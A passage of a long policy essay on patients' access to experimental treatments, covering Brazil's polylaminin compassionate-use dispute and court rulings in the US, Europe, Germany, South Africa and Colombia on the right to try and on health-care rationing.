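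Anvisa authorised a phase 1 trial on 5 January 2026. The sponsor, the Brazilian company Cristália, would treat five adults with complete spinal cord injuries in the middle of the back (T2 to T10) within 72 hours of the accident. The purpose was to check safety, but the trial was small even for that. If the injection caused a serious complication in one patient in ten, there would be about a 41% chance of it occurring in at least one of the five.

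By this time the early results had made the news, and many paralysed people and their families wanted polylaminin immediately. They could seek it through compassionate use, under a 2013 Anvisa resolution, RDC 38. Anvisa requires patients to have a serious, debilitating or life-threatening disease and no satisfactory registered alternative. The prescribing doctor must weigh the risks and benefits, explain them, obtain consent and follow the patient closely. Anvisa also says that these programmes must not delay a trial and that patients should join the trial whenever possible.

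Some patients went to court to get into the programme. Carvalho and colleagues describe one case in which a federal court in the region that includes São Paulo ordered Anvisa to let a woman with tetraplegia into the programme and not to penalise the laboratory that supplied the substance.

Carvalho and colleagues argue that this order contradicted Theme 500, the STF's bar on making the state supply experimental drugs. The bar does not fit the case very well, because under compassionate use the company donates the drug. The state paid nothing, and the woman was only asking Anvisa not to block the treatment. ADI 5501 is a closer precedent, because in that case the STF refused to let a patient's consent replace Anvisa's review. But that case concerned a law for everyone with cancer, while this order made an exception for one person.

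The distinction also affects which judges hear these cases. TRF3's *Relatório CGDAS 7 de maio* (2026) summarises a ruling that suits for compassionate use without state funding are disputes about regulation. They therefore fall outside the specialised health unit, which handles only claims for medicines from the state. As a result, the requests with the least evidence may go to judges with less practice in reading medical evidence.

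On 15 April Anvisa sent judges a technical note warning that requests through the courts had risen sharply, that nobody fully understood how polylaminin worked, and that the injection itself could cause infection, bleeding or further nerve damage. Judges who handle health cases in the state of Ceará did not receive it until July, with the Corregedoria-Geral da Justiça do Ceará's *Ofício Circular nº 385/2026/CGJCE* (2026).

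### Nine deaths and a new limit

By October, 119 people had received polylaminin outside the trial and nine had died, according to MS Notícias' *Anvisa restringe uso da polilaminina após nove mortes* (2026). Anvisa had learned of five of the deaths between January and March. It consulted neurologists, neurosurgeons and representatives of the Federal Council of Medicine, who unanimously advised against widening access. The agency then limited compassionate use to patients who met the trial's criteria (an injury between T2 and T10 no more than 72 hours old) until there is more evidence on safety.

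Cristália denies any link between the deaths and the substance, and says that none of the nine patients met the trial's criteria. Sampaio said in August that the deaths were unrelated, and Diário do Nordeste's *Sete pacientes que usaram polilaminina antes de estudos clínicos morreram no Brasil* (2026) reports that Anvisa supported this at the time. The company may well be right, since people with severe spinal injuries often die of infections or breathing problems. But if the patients who died were the ones who did not meet the criteria, that also supports Anvisa, because applying the criteria is then an obvious precaution.

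Sampaio objects to the limit. She told senators in June that RDC 38 allows the use of a new drug outside a trial without requiring patients to meet the trial's criteria, and that Anvisa was already insisting on those criteria without justification (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2026). In October she called the restrictions illegal (O Tempo, *Anvisa anuncia restrições e 'aperta' regras para uso da polilaminina*, 2026). She also objects that few people can get to an operating theatre in time, and she wants Anvisa to include people with complete injuries elsewhere in the spine and people who have been paralysed for years.

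She has a point about the text if RDC 38 contains no such condition. But the resolution requires promising early data, and the eight patients in the pilot were having surgery to relieve pressure on the spinal cord. Their results give little reason to expect that polylaminin would help someone injured years ago. Anvisa could therefore refuse many of these patients without relying on the trial's criteria.

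Reports also disagree about whether the trial has begun. In September, Freire reported that recruitment would open on the 24th at two hospitals in São Paulo. Two days later Spinassé (2026), in *Laboratório anuncia novos estudos clínicos com polilaminina*, wrote that Cristália was starting phase 1. On 22 October, MS Notícias reported that the trial had not started because the company had been unable to recruit patients. These accounts are consistent if recruitment opened in September but nobody had enrolled four weeks later. According to the latest news, 119 people had received polylaminin and none of the trial's five places had been filled.

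### How access outside a trial weakens it

To join the polylaminin trial, patients must have a particular injury, have surgery at one of two hospitals within three days, and complete six months of follow-up. Someone who can get the same substance from a surgeon nearby has little reason to accept these conditions. Later trials are even harder to fill, because they usually compare the new treatment with an existing one, and a patient who enrols may not get the new one.

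The polylaminin trial is only partial evidence for this. Its criteria were so narrow that recruitment would have been slow anyway, and many of the 119 would not have qualified. The company also opened the trial more than eight months after Anvisa gave permission. But Anvisa's new limit could make competition for patients worse, because everyone who can now get polylaminin through compassionate use is, on paper, the kind of patient the trial needs. To prevent this, Anvisa would have to ask each applicant why they could not join the trial.

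Outside access can also weaken a trial that recruits enough patients. Suppose a treatment raises the recovery rate from 15% to 35%. A conventional trial would need about 70 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If some patients in the comparison group get the treatment elsewhere, more of that group recovers, and the difference shrinks and becomes harder to detect.

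| Share of the comparison group that gets the treatment elsewhere | Recoveries in the comparison group | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 70 |
| 15% | 18% | 102 |
| 30% | 21% | 158 |
| 50% | 25% | 326 |

In the last case, the trial would need more than four times as many patients, when fewer of them had any reason to enrol. The researchers might run out of money or volunteers, or finish with too few patients and wrongly conclude that the treatment doesn't work.

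Results from people treated outside the trial do not make up for this, because they are hard to interpret. Nine of the 119 patients died, or 7.6%. If 8% of such patients normally die within the same period, there is no sign that polylaminin did harm, but if 3% do, deaths were about two and a half times as common as expected. Nobody can tell which is right without a comparable group of untreated patients. The 119 also had different injuries and may have had very different follow-up. Anvisa warned judges that doctors may fail to record side effects properly in these programmes.

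Reports of success have the same weakness. In August, according to MS Notícias, Sampaio presented data on 17 of the more than 100 people treated by then. He reported that ten of the 17 had improved on the scale doctors use to grade spinal injuries, but the patients not included might have done better or worse. Diário do Nordeste, which also gave a total of 17 patients, counted seven deaths. If all seven were in that group, 41% of it died, compared with only two known deaths among the other hundred or so patients. The 17 may have had newer and more severe injuries, or doctors may have followed the rest less closely.

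With proper records, doctors could have learned a good deal about safety from 119 patients. A complication that affects one patient in 40 would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a group that size, compared with about 12% in a trial of five. Researchers would still have needed a comparison group to distinguish many complications from the effects of the injury.

Each patient who gets the treatment makes it harder to refuse the next. Some patients improve, whether or not the treatment is the cause, and tell others. In Italy, families pointed to children who were still receiving the infusions, and that comparison became the discrimination claim in *Durisotto*. In Brazil, patients' accounts of feeling better persuaded judges to order phosphoethanolamine, and pressure from patients and their supporters then helped persuade Congress to legalise it. Adriana Barbato, a federal public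 defender, told the Senate hearing that when the media celebrate a treatment, everyone suddenly wants it and many lawsuits follow.

Officials who later restrict a treatment have to justify the restriction to people who have already seen others receive it, and early access has made the evidence they need harder to collect. Anvisa's October limit was milder than a ban and came after nine deaths, but the substance's best-known researcher still condemned it on social media.

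### Patients who cannot wait for the results

In February, Brazil's main association of neurologists, which represents more than 5,000 of them, recommended using new therapies only within approved trials, according to Jornal do Tocantins' *Entidades científicas alertam que substância que trata lesões medulares precisa de mais*. A person with a fatal disease may reasonably question this caution, because the risk of death from an untested drug matters much less to someone who will die within months.

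Mayana Zatz, a geneticist at the University of São Paulo, made this argument at the Senate hearing. Her team is studying whether the Zika virus can destroy brain tumours. About two years earlier, the father of a girl in a coma had gone to court to get the virus for her. The researchers injected it once but did not get permission for the other two injections in their protocol, and she died. Zatz wants dying patients, or their parents, to have more say, and described a patient who accepts death but does not want to "die in vain".

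That wish is a good argument for letting very sick people into trials, which often exclude them. It is a weaker argument for treating them outside trials, because doctors learn little from a death if nobody has planned what to measure. In the girl's case, the compromise worked badly. She had a third of the planned treatment, which gave her less chance of benefit than the full course, and researchers learned almost nothing about whether it could help anyone else.

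Spinal injuries are urgent too, though they are not always fatal. If polylaminin works only in the first 72 hours, a patient injured today cannot benefit from a trial that ends years from now. People who have been paralysed for years lose something with each year of delay, but they may still be able to have the treatment if the trials succeed, and there is less evidence that it would help them. Yet they are among the people to whom Sampaio most wants to extend access.

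For some diseases, a trial may never be run. Ricardo Agostinho's son Raffael has Olmsted syndrome, which causes painful, thickened skin on the hands and feet and can destroy fingers and toes. When he was diagnosed, his family learned of only 73 registered patients worldwide. In 2020, French doctors published results from five teenagers who had come to them in wheelchairs and could put their feet on the ground again after taking erlotinib, a drug already sold for cancer. Agostinho sued for the drug that year, and in 2023 the court refused because there was not enough scientific proof. Donations have kept Raffael on erlotinib, at a lower dose than his doctor wants. His father told senators that Raffael now sleeps, goes to school and smiles.

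Erlotinib's effects in people are far better known than those of phosphoethanolamine or polylaminin, and only its use in this disease is new. Telling Raffael to wait for a large trial makes little sense when, as his father says, no company has a commercial reason to run one. A judge could order the drug on condition that his doctors record the dose, side effects and results in a form that others could combine with reports on similar patients. Because there are so few patients, even one well-documented case would add to what doctors know.

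Public pressure can also get a trial started. Phosphoethanolamine had been around since the 1980s, but the São Paulo trial began only after thousands of people had sued. The state probably would not have paid for it otherwise. The trial gave patients a clear answer, though not the one they hoped for. In Italy, families' protests led parliament to set aside money for a trial, but the experts found nothing fit to test.

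Anvisa's approval of the polylaminin trial is harder to attribute to pressure. The resolution approving it, cited in Observatório RX's *Polilaminina Uma esperança brasileira para a regeneração da medula espinhal* (2026), lists applications filed in 2022 and 2023, before the substance became famous. Publicity may or may not have sped up the decision.

Patients could press for more trial places and for hospitals closer to where accidents happen. Spinassé reports that centres in the state of Espírito Santo may take part in phase 2. Theme 500 lets a patient go to court when Anvisa takes too long over an application to register a drug, but it doesn't help when a company takes eight months to open a trial that Anvisa has already approved.

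## The claim to be left free to take the risk

The Brazilian woman with tetraplegia who went to court over polylaminin needed Anvisa's permission but no public money. Patients in other countries have tried to turn that kind of request into a general right. Their argument has four premises:

1. Competent adults may accept serious risks to their own life and health.
2. A dying person with no treatments left has little to lose by trying an unproven one.
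3. The state may restrict a competent adult's choices only to protect other people.
4. A patient who takes an untested drug from a willing supplier endangers nobody else.

If all four are true, the state may not come between the patient and the supplier.

Most of the argument relies on the rule in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's freedom may be restricted only to prevent harm to others. If the rule has no exceptions, a healthy person can claim the same freedom as a dying one. Few governments accept it in that form, since they require seat belts and prescriptions partly to protect people from themselves. Patients' lawyers therefore usually argue that dying people should be exempt from such protections because they have so little to lose.

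### What a dying patient can lose

In the 1970s many Americans with cancer took laetrile, a name for several compounds related to amygdalin, which occurs in the kernels of most fruits. Fifteen states made it legal within their borders. Federal law still barred shipping unapproved drugs between states, and in 1975 a group of terminally ill patients and their spouses sued to stop the government from enforcing the ban. They won in the lower courts. The appeals judges thought the words "safe" and "effective" could not reasonably be applied to people who would die of cancer whatever anyone did. They allowed these patients to receive laetrile injections under a doctor's supervision.

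In *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. Justice Thurgood Marshall explained that a drug is effective if it does what its maker promises, which might be to prolong life or reduce pain, even if it cures no one. He added that a drug is unsafe for anyone, including the dying, if its possible benefit does not make up for the harm it might do.

Marshall also doubted that these patients had nothing to lose, since some might give up a conventional treatment that would have helped. Doctors often cannot tell who is terminally ill except in retrospect, because some cancers respond unexpectedly. This argument is a good reply to a patient who wants laetrile instead of chemotherapy, but it is weaker when the patient has already tried the conventional treatments.

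A terminally ill patient can still lose time by taking a risky drug. Suppose someone has a year to live, and a drug offers a 5% chance of two extra years and a 15% chance of death within a month. The average gain is 1.2 months (5% of 24) and the average loss is 1.65 months (15% of 11), so the drug shortens life on average. If the same person had only three months left, the average loss would be 0.3 months, and the drug would be worth trying. But the average doesn't settle the matter, because a parent of small children may reasonably prefer a slim chance of two extra years to the near certainty of living one. That is a strong reason to leave the choice to the patient, provided somebody can tell them roughly what the odds are.

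In *Rutherford*, the Supreme Court interpreted a statute and did not decide whether the constitution protects the choice. When the case went back to the appeals court, that court rejected the constitutional claim too. Marshall had noted that the National Cancer Institute wanted to test laetrile. The results of its test, published in 1982, covered 178 patients. Laetrile gave them no substantive benefit, and some had dangerous levels of cyanide in their blood.

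### Consent when nobody knows the odds

Brazil's Supreme Court held in the phosphoethanolamine case that a patient's consent was not enough because nobody could tell patients what the risks were. That goes too far as a general rule. People can agree to an unknown risk if they understand that it is unknown, as volunteers for phase 1 trials do.

A doctor can also tell such a patient that, based on the FDA's pass rates, a drug that has completed phase 1 has an 8 to 10% chance of getting through phases 2 and 3. The doctor can add that phase 1 trials are too small to rule out rare harms.

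The harder problem is who explains the risk. In the Abigail Alliance case, dying patients sought drugs that had passed phase 1. After they lost, their co-plaintiff, the Washington Legal Foundation, issued a press release, *Court Denies Terminally Ill Patients Access to Experimental Drugs* (2007), that described such drugs as already established to be safe. If the patients' own advocates put it that way, a company with a drug to sell is unlikely to be more careful.

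Marshall was thinking of the sellers when he listed supposed cancer cures that Americans had bought since the turn of the century, including coloured floodlamps and a paste made with limburger cheese. He said he was not questioning the sincerity of laetrile's supporters. But he argued that if safety and effectiveness did not matter for dying patients, the FDA would have no authority over any drug offered to them.

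One way to limit exploitation is to limit the price. At the time of the Abigail Alliance case, FDA rules let companies recover the cost of supplying an experimental drug under early-access programmes, but not make a profit. The patients wanted the judges to strike down that rule too because, probably correctly, they thought it discouraged companies from taking part. But a company that can profit from an unproven drug also has more reason to exaggerate its promise and less reason to finish testing it. Even if patients should be free to take risks with their own bodies, it doesn't follow that companies should be free to charge whatever they like.

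### A constitutional right after phase 1

Frank Burroughs named the Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs after his daughter, who died of cancer in 2001. The group wanted the FDA to let companies sell some drugs to dying patients after phase 1. FDA officials replied in April 2003 that most experimental cancer drugs could be lethally toxic and that the plan would give "almost total weight" to early availability. The Alliance then sued, arguing that the ban on such sales deprived its members of liberty without due process of law.

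A trial judge dismissed the case, but in 2006 two of three judges on a federal appeals panel in Washington disagreed. They found that mentally competent, terminally ill adults with no approved options left had a constitutional right to access drugs that the FDA had judged safe enough, after phase 1, for larger trials. The panel did not order anyone to hand over a drug. The case would have gone back to the trial judge for strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in US law, which would have required the FDA to show that its policy was narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest.

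That never happened, because all ten judges of the D.C. Circuit reheard the case. In *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007), they ruled against the patients by eight votes to two. Judge Thomas Griffith, who had dissented in 2006, wrote for the majority, and Judge Judith Rogers, who had written the panel's opinion, now dissented.

Griffith and Rogers both relied on *Washington v. Glucksberg*, a 1997 Supreme Court case about assisted suicide. Under that case, a right that the Constitution doesn't mention gets special protection only if it is "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition" and essential to a free society. Judges must first describe the right carefully. Griffith described it as access to experimental drugs, and Rogers as the right to try to save one's own life. The choice of description did much to decide the case, because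 preserving one's life has a much longer history than clinical trials do.

The Alliance argued that no American government had reviewed whether drugs worked until 1962. Griffith replied that governments had regulated drug safety for much longer. Virginia passed a law about dispensing drugs in 1736, at least 25 states and territories had laws against impure drugs by 1870, and Congress required proof of safety in 1938. He added that officials could not have tested efficacy properly before modern controlled trials existed. He also wrote that a past lack of regulation does not prove a right, since by that reasoning people would have a right to drive at any speed because speed limits are recent.

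Rogers answered that the early laws dealt with fraud, poisons and adulterated goods, and did not stop a doctor from giving a dying patient a new remedy. For more than half of the country's history, people could get any new drug without government interference. She pointed out that even in 2007, doctors wrote about a fifth of prescriptions for uses the FDA had not approved.

Rogers reads the old laws more accurately, because a ban on impure quinine is weak evidence of how the law treated untested drugs. But Griffith explains well why there were no laws on untested drugs, so it is hard to treat their absence as evidence of a tradition of freedom.

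They also disagreed about older legal doctrines that excuse people who act to save a life, such as self-defence, or penalise those who block a rescue. Griffith held that these doctrines cover only necessary measures, and that nobody could call a drug necessary before trials showed that it worked. He cited a figure that only 5% of cancer drugs entering trials are eventually approved. Rogers thought he had confused what is necessary with what is sufficient. She wrote that, by his reasoning, a driver heading for a cliff does not need to brake, because nobody can know beforehand whether the car will stop.

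Her logic is sound, because a patient who takes nothing has no chance. But an experimental drug usually fails and can kill, whereas brakes usually work and braking rarely makes a crash worse. The comparison shows that dying patients have a real interest in trying a drug, but not how much weight that interest should have.

Rogers also relied on the abortion cases, in which the Supreme Court had required an exception where the mother's life or health was at risk. The Court overruled those cases in 2022, using the same test of history and tradition that Griffith had applied, so a patient would find the dissent's position harder to defend today.

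Griffith also objected in a footnote that the right the Alliance claimed began when a drug passed phase 1, a stage in the FDA's own regulations. If the agency required more testing before human trials, the constitutional right would shrink. Rogers replied that the Alliance had anticipated a limit that the government could justify. Her answer works if the right is a broad one to try to save one's life and phase 1 is only where the government's reasons for interfering become weaker.

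Because the majority found no fundamental right, the FDA needed only a rational basis for its policy, and the Alliance had to prove that there was none. Protecting patients from drugs with unknown effects easily met that standard, so the agency never had to produce evidence about how many people would leave trials or how many would die sooner. Strict scrutiny would have required that evidence, but judges would then have had to decide how much evidence a cancer drug needs. Griffith wanted Congress and the FDA to decide that, and noted that the agency had already proposed wider access in December 2006. The Supreme Court declined to hear the Alliance's appeal in January 2008 (docket in CertPool, *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach*, 2008).

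### Whether anyone else is at risk

*Hristozov and Others v. Bulgaria* (2012), a European Court of Human Rights case, tested the argument where price was not an issue. It concerned nine people with terminal cancer and the mother of one of them. They wanted MBVax Coley Fluid, an experimental bacterial vaccine. Its Canadian maker offered it free to a private clinic in Sofia in return for data on how each patient fared. No country had authorised it for sale, though several, including Germany and the United States, had allowed compassionate use. Bulgaria allowed medicines it had not authorised itself only if another country had authorised them, so its medicines agency refused every request. Four of the patients had died by March 2012.

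There was less evidence for the product than in the American case. The company described its own work as pre-clinical, and the two sides disagreed about whether a phase 1 trial had started in Germany. Even the right that the American panel found in 2006 would probably not have covered these patients.

The patients relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges could have treated the case as a liberty claim, in which the state was interfering with a choice, or as a claim that the state owed patients better rules. They saw no need to choose between the two, because either way they had to weigh the patients' interests against the public's.

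The judges of the European Court of Human Rights accepted that dying patients have a stronger interest than others in trying untested treatments. They also identified three public concerns: vulnerable patients might harm themselves, exceptions might weaken the general ban on unauthorised medicines, and people might stop joining trials. They saw a clear trend in Europe towards allowing exceptions, but no settled agreement on the conditions. They therefore gave Bulgaria a wide "margin of appreciation", the latitude the Court leaves to national governments, and held by four votes to three that Bulgaria had stayed within it.

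Judge De Gaetano, joined by Judge Vučinić, thought the patients were only asking the state to "get out of the way". He objected that nobody had weighed the patients' interests when the health ministry wrote the rule, and that other countries allowed such products without ruining their systems for approving drugs. Bulgaria could have required that the possible benefits justify the risks, that doctors explain what was unknown, and that access not obstruct trials.

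Judge Kalaydjieva, who also dissented, pointed out that officials had never told the patients of any specific danger. She also asked whether the restriction came down to money. One patient, Petrov, had gone to Germany and received the product seven times for free. He came home because he could not afford to live there or pay the clinic, and he died that December.

The dissenters had the better argument about these ten people. Nobody showed that a Bulgarian trial would lose volunteers, and Mill's rule excludes protecting patients from themselves as a reason for interfering. The concern about weakening the general ban is more serious, as the Stamina case in Italy soon showed. The Sofia clinic also fits that concern, because health officials struck it off the register in October 2011 for breaching medical standards. The clinic was still contesting that decision when the judgment came out.

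But the majority did not hold that Bulgaria had struck the best balance, or even a good one. Bulgaria could have adopted De Gaetano's conditions without contradicting the judgment. The court took this approach again in the Stamina case.

### Germany's answer on payment

In Germany the argument for leaving patients free became an argument about who should pay. A boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, the disease Jacob Gunvalson had, was receiving "bioresonance therapy", an alternative treatment that used electromagnetic signals and had no accepted evidence behind it. No law stopped him from receiving it, but the public insurer refused to reimburse his parents. Germany's highest court for social insurance sided with the insurer in 1997. The Federal Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, overturned that decision on 6 December 2005.

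The judges began with the fact that the state requires most people to pay into public health insurance and promises them necessary treatment in return. They reasoned that it cannot then tell a person with a fatal illness to find the money elsewhere simply because medicine has no accepted treatment to offer. They therefore based a claim right on a right to freedom, together with the right to life and the state's social duties.

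German lawyers call this the Nikolaus decision, after the saint's day on which the judges issued it. Ettelt (2018), in *Access to treatment and the constitutional right to health in Germany*, sums up its three conditions:

1. The illness is life-threatening.
2. No alternative treatment is available.
3. There is some indication that the treatment could help the patient.

Parliament wrote the conditions into the social insurance code from 2012 and extended them to illnesses of comparable seriousness.

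The German evidence condition is easy to meet, since it requires only a "not entirely remote" prospect of a cure or a noticeable improvement. Judges may compare the patient's progress with that of similar patients and consider the treating doctor's opinion. Brazil's evidence rules for drugs outside the public lists would exclude nearly everything the German test was meant to allow. The German approach helps patients with rare diseases, but Duchenne progresses at different speeds in different boys, so a good year may have nothing to do with the treatment.

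The health economist Wasem objected that insurers with limited money should pay only for cost-effective treatments, which first requires proof that the treatments work. This objection would not apply to the patients in Washington or Sofia, who were not asking for public money.

German courts have struggled with the three conditions ever since, according to Ettelt, who studied cases that cancer patients brought between 2005 and 2015. One dispute is whether patients can still use the conditions after the committee that decides which treatments insurers cover has rejected a treatment. According to lecture notes from the Universität Hamburg, the highest social court decided in 2006 that they could not, while the Constitutional Court left room for such claims in 2007. In 2011 the committee changed its procedure so that its general assessments leave these individual exceptions aside.

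The disagreement has continued. *Stellungnahme* (Höfling, 2024), a submission to the Constitutional Court on behalf of a patients' foundation, focuses on whether the "blocking effect" of an official rejection is compatible with the 2005 order. Brazil's Supreme Court has accepted a similar effect, since a patient there cannot get a drug that Conitec has lawfully rejected.

The Constitutional Court has been careful not to expand the right. Its decision *1 BvR 2056/12* (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2015) limited the constitutional claim to life-threatening or regularly fatal illnesses, although the statute by then went further. In December 2025 the court dismissed a complaint from a man with Duchenne, born in 2004, who wanted his insurer to pay for a drug outside its approved use (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2025). He had a nonsense mutation, the genetic fault that ataluren, the drug Jacob Gunvalson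 sued for, was designed to overcome. Part of the ruling concerned how fully a claimant must set out the case for such a right.

### Legislatures say yes

American patients had more success with politicians than with judges. Starting with Colorado in 2014, about forty states passed "right to try" laws, and in May 2018 President Trump signed a federal Right to Try Act. To qualify, patients must have a life-threatening disease, have exhausted approved treatments, and be unable to join a trial of the drug. A doctor must certify this and cannot be paid by the manufacturer for doing so, and the patient must consent in writing. The drug must have completed phase 1, and its maker must still be developing it. When a case meets these conditions, neither the FDA nor an ethics committee has to approve the treatment.

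These terms closely resemble the right that the appeals panel found in 2006. They also address one of the main objections to the liberty argument, because patients qualify only if they cannot join a trial, so giving them access does not take volunteers away from trials.

The Act gives patients a liberty right but expressly does not entitle them to a drug. A company may refuse to supply one for any reason, and the Act protects it from lawsuits over the refusal. Companies that do supply a drug may charge no more than their costs.

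Few patients have benefited from the Act, and the FDA's tallies for its first years covered little more than a dozen drugs. The agency had rarely been the obstacle. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2017 that the FDA had allowed about 99% of nearly 5,800 requests for expanded access over four years. Often it is the company that refuses, because it has made only enough of the drug for its trials or fears that a death outside a trial will damage the drug's prospects. The Act is meant to ease that fear by limiting how the FDA may use the results of such treatment when it reviews a drug.

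That protection also means doctors learn less from the results. Companies send the FDA only a yearly summary of doses, patients, uses and serious side effects. Matthew Bellina, a former naval aviator with the nerve disease ALS, is one of the four people after whom Congress named the Act. He received a stem-cell treatment called NurOwn under it and reported that he had improved. In 2020 the company announced that NurOwn had missed its main goal in a phase 3 trial. The treatment may still have helped Bellina, but one patient's progress is not enough to tell.

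Some states have gone further. In 2022 Arizona extended its law to treatments that a laboratory designs for one person based on their genes. Such a treatment cannot go through ordinary trials, because nobody else will ever take it, so requiring phase 1 would amount to a ban.

In 2023 Montana opened its right-to-try law to people who are not dying. In 2025 it passed a Right to Compute Act and also began licensing "experimental treatment centres", where patients can buy drugs that have completed only phase 1 trials. The centres must set aside 2% of their net profits to help Montana residents get access.

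If the patient doesn't have to be dying, the argument can no longer rest on how little the patient has to lose. A one-in-500 risk of death shortens life by an average of about four hours for someone with three months to live, and by about a month for someone with forty years. A phase 1 trial with 80 people has only a 15% chance of detecting a risk that size. A healthy customer who still wants to accept that risk has to rely entirely on Mill's rule, which American courts have not accepted as a reason to set aside drug law.

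Federal law also limits what Montana can offer. A state cannot lift the federal ban on shipping unapproved drugs across state lines, just as fifteen states could not lift it for laetrile. The federal Right to Try Act covers only life-threatening diseases. A Montana centre that sells a healthy customer an experimental drug from another state therefore depends on federal officials choosing not to enforce the ban.

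## Scarce money and who wins in court

The patients in Washington and Sofia asked officials not to block their access to treatment. Most people who sue for treatment also want a public health system to pay, and officials can refuse for two reasons. They may doubt that the treatment is safe and works, or accept that it works but decide that the money would do more good elsewhere. Further trials can resolve doubts about safety and effectiveness, but only a lower price or a larger budget can resolve the objection about money.

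### Dialysis in Durban

Thiagraj Soobramoney was 41, unemployed and diabetic, and had already had a stroke when his kidneys failed in 1996. Dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood, could have prolonged his life, and nobody disputed that it worked. He paid for private treatment two or three times a week, at about R1,000 a session, until his money ran out. In July 1997 he asked the High Court to order Addington Hospital, a state hospital in Durban, to treat him. He lost, and in November the Constitutional Court of South Africa unanimously dismissed his appeal in *Soobramoney v Minister of Health (KwaZulu-Natal)* (1997).

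The hospital had 20 dialysis machines, some in poor condition. Each session took four hours, plus two for cleaning, and as with computing capacity, an hour used by one person was unavailable to everyone else. Doctors therefore followed a rule of automatically treating anyone with acute kidney failure, which dialysis usually cures in four to six weeks. Patients with chronic failure, which is irreversible, got dialysis only if they were eligible for a kidney transplant, and only until they received one. Soobramoney's heart disease ruled out a transplant.

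The machines helped more people under this rule. A place that one chronic patient would occupy all year could be used to cure about nine to thirteen acute patients, one after another, and a transplant eventually frees a chronic patient's place.

Soobramoney relied on the right to life and on section 27(3) of the constitution, under which nobody may be refused emergency treatment. The judges held that an emergency is a sudden catastrophe, and cited an Indian case in which several state hospitals turned away a man who had fallen off a train, although some of them had room for him. Soobramoney's condition was permanent, and the judges thought treating it as an emergency would put terminal illness ahead of preventive care and all other treatment.

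That left the ordinary right of access to health care, which depends on available resources. The province had overspent its health budget by R152 million the year before and expected to overspend by R700 million that year. The kidney unit was treating 85 patients on machines meant for about 60. Only about 30% of chronic patients met the guidelines, so admitting every chronic patient would have more than tripled the number treated, at roughly R60,000 each per year. Soobramoney suggested keeping the unit open longer, since some of its nurses were already working extra shifts elsewhere. The judges replied that the hospital would have to pay for the overtime and that the machines were wearing out.

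The judges said a court would be "slow to interfere with rational decisions taken in good faith" by politicians and medical authorities. Nobody had argued that the guidelines were unreasonable or that the hospital had applied them unfairly. In a separate opinion, Justice Albie Sachs added that a hospital with no principled criteria would be easier to challenge than one with them. Five years later the government lost the nevirapine case, in which money was hardly an obstacle.

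Soobramoney's lawyer argued that the state could find more money, but the judges never examined whether the province's budget was reasonable. They answered that treating everyone in his condition would make "substantial inroads" into the health budget, but did not estimate how many people that would be. Scott and Alston, in *Adjudicating Constitutional Priorities in a Transnational Context*, argue that the judgment would cause problems if later courts copied it. According to ESCR-Net's *Soobramoney v. Minister of Health (Kwazulu-Natal)*, the later *Grootboom* ruling eased such concerns with its stricter test of reasonableness.

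Judges who leave budgets alone can still examine how officials spend them. *Can Judges Ration with Compassion?* (Newdick, 2018) describes an English case in which a health authority refused to fund sex reassignment surgery for anyone. The authority had demanded randomised trials, which were unlikely because there were so few patients, and had ignored the applicants' needs. The court overturned the ban but did not order the surgery, so the authority had to decide again. Newdick, who sits on an English committee that advises on such decisions, recommends returning decisions to officials in this way as a general rule. He also warns that if judges send every refusal back, officials may give in to everyone who sues.

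A liberty right would not have helped Soobramoney, who was already free to buy dialysis but could not afford it. Using such a freedom can also leave other patients worse off. Quebec banned private insurance for care that the public system provided, to protect that system. Canada's Supreme Court struck down the ban because it made people wait longer and the government had not shown that lifting it would do substantial harm. Israel's attorney general stopped patients from paying public hospitals extra to choose their doctor, and Israel's Supreme Court upheld that ban because wealthier patients were drawing doctors away from needier ones.

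### Colombia's list of exclusions

By 2008 Colombians were bringing so many *tutela* lawsuits that the country's Constitutional Court stopped treating each one as a separate dispute. In *Sentencia 760 de 2008* (2008), better known as T-760, the judges decided several patients' claims together and then addressed the rules behind them. They later explained in *Auto 110/11* (2011) that years of individual orders had not stopped the same violations from recurring. Regulators still had not made the decisions that would let people get care without suing.

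The judgment contains 16 corrective orders, by the Corte Constitucional's later count. One of the main orders required the government to merge two benefit packages, because people in the subsidised scheme for the poor were entitled to less than people who paid contributions. The judges have supervised the orders ever since, and almost eighteen years after the judgment they were still dealing with how much money the system needs. In March 2026, according to Rama Judicial's *Noticias y principales acontecimientos Sentencia Tutela T-760 del 2008*, they called a technical meeting about the UPC, the sum insurers receive each year for each member.

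Colombia's Congress turned the right into a statute in February 2015, after the Constitutional Court had reviewed the bill. The Congreso de la República's *Ley Estatutaria 1751 de 2015* (2015) makes health a fundamental right, but article 15 lists things that public health money may not buy. The health minister, Alejandro Gaviria, summed up the six grounds for exclusion in the newspaper La Patria:

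1. The treatment is cosmetic.
2. It is still experimental.
3. It is not safe and effective.
4. It has no clinical effectiveness.
5. The regulator, Invima, has not approved it.
6. Patients would have to go abroad for it.

In Colombia, people can nominate treatments for exclusion twice a year. A technical group gives its opinion, patients who might be affected can respond, and the health ministry publishes the result. Each exclusion needs a reason, whereas in Brazil patients have to justify an exception for an unlisted drug.

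Price is not one of the six reasons, so officials cannot put an approved, effective drug on the list for costing too much. A Colombian who wanted the state to pay for polylaminin would still fail on at least two of the six. The law deals with cost in other ways. For example, the state must intervene in the market for medicines to prevent unequal access, according to the text in Función Pública's *Ley 1751 de 2015* (2015). This keeps the argument about evidence separate from the argument about money, but it leaves judges with little to say to a patient whose drug works and would use up the budget.

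The ban on experimental treatments is broad enough that in September 2020 the government asked the Council of State, its highest legal adviser, whether the ban stopped it from spending health money on COVID-19 vaccine research or on the advance payments manufacturers wanted (Consejo de Estado, *Recursos públicos para la vacuna contra la COVID-19*, 2020).

### What Costa Rican patients won

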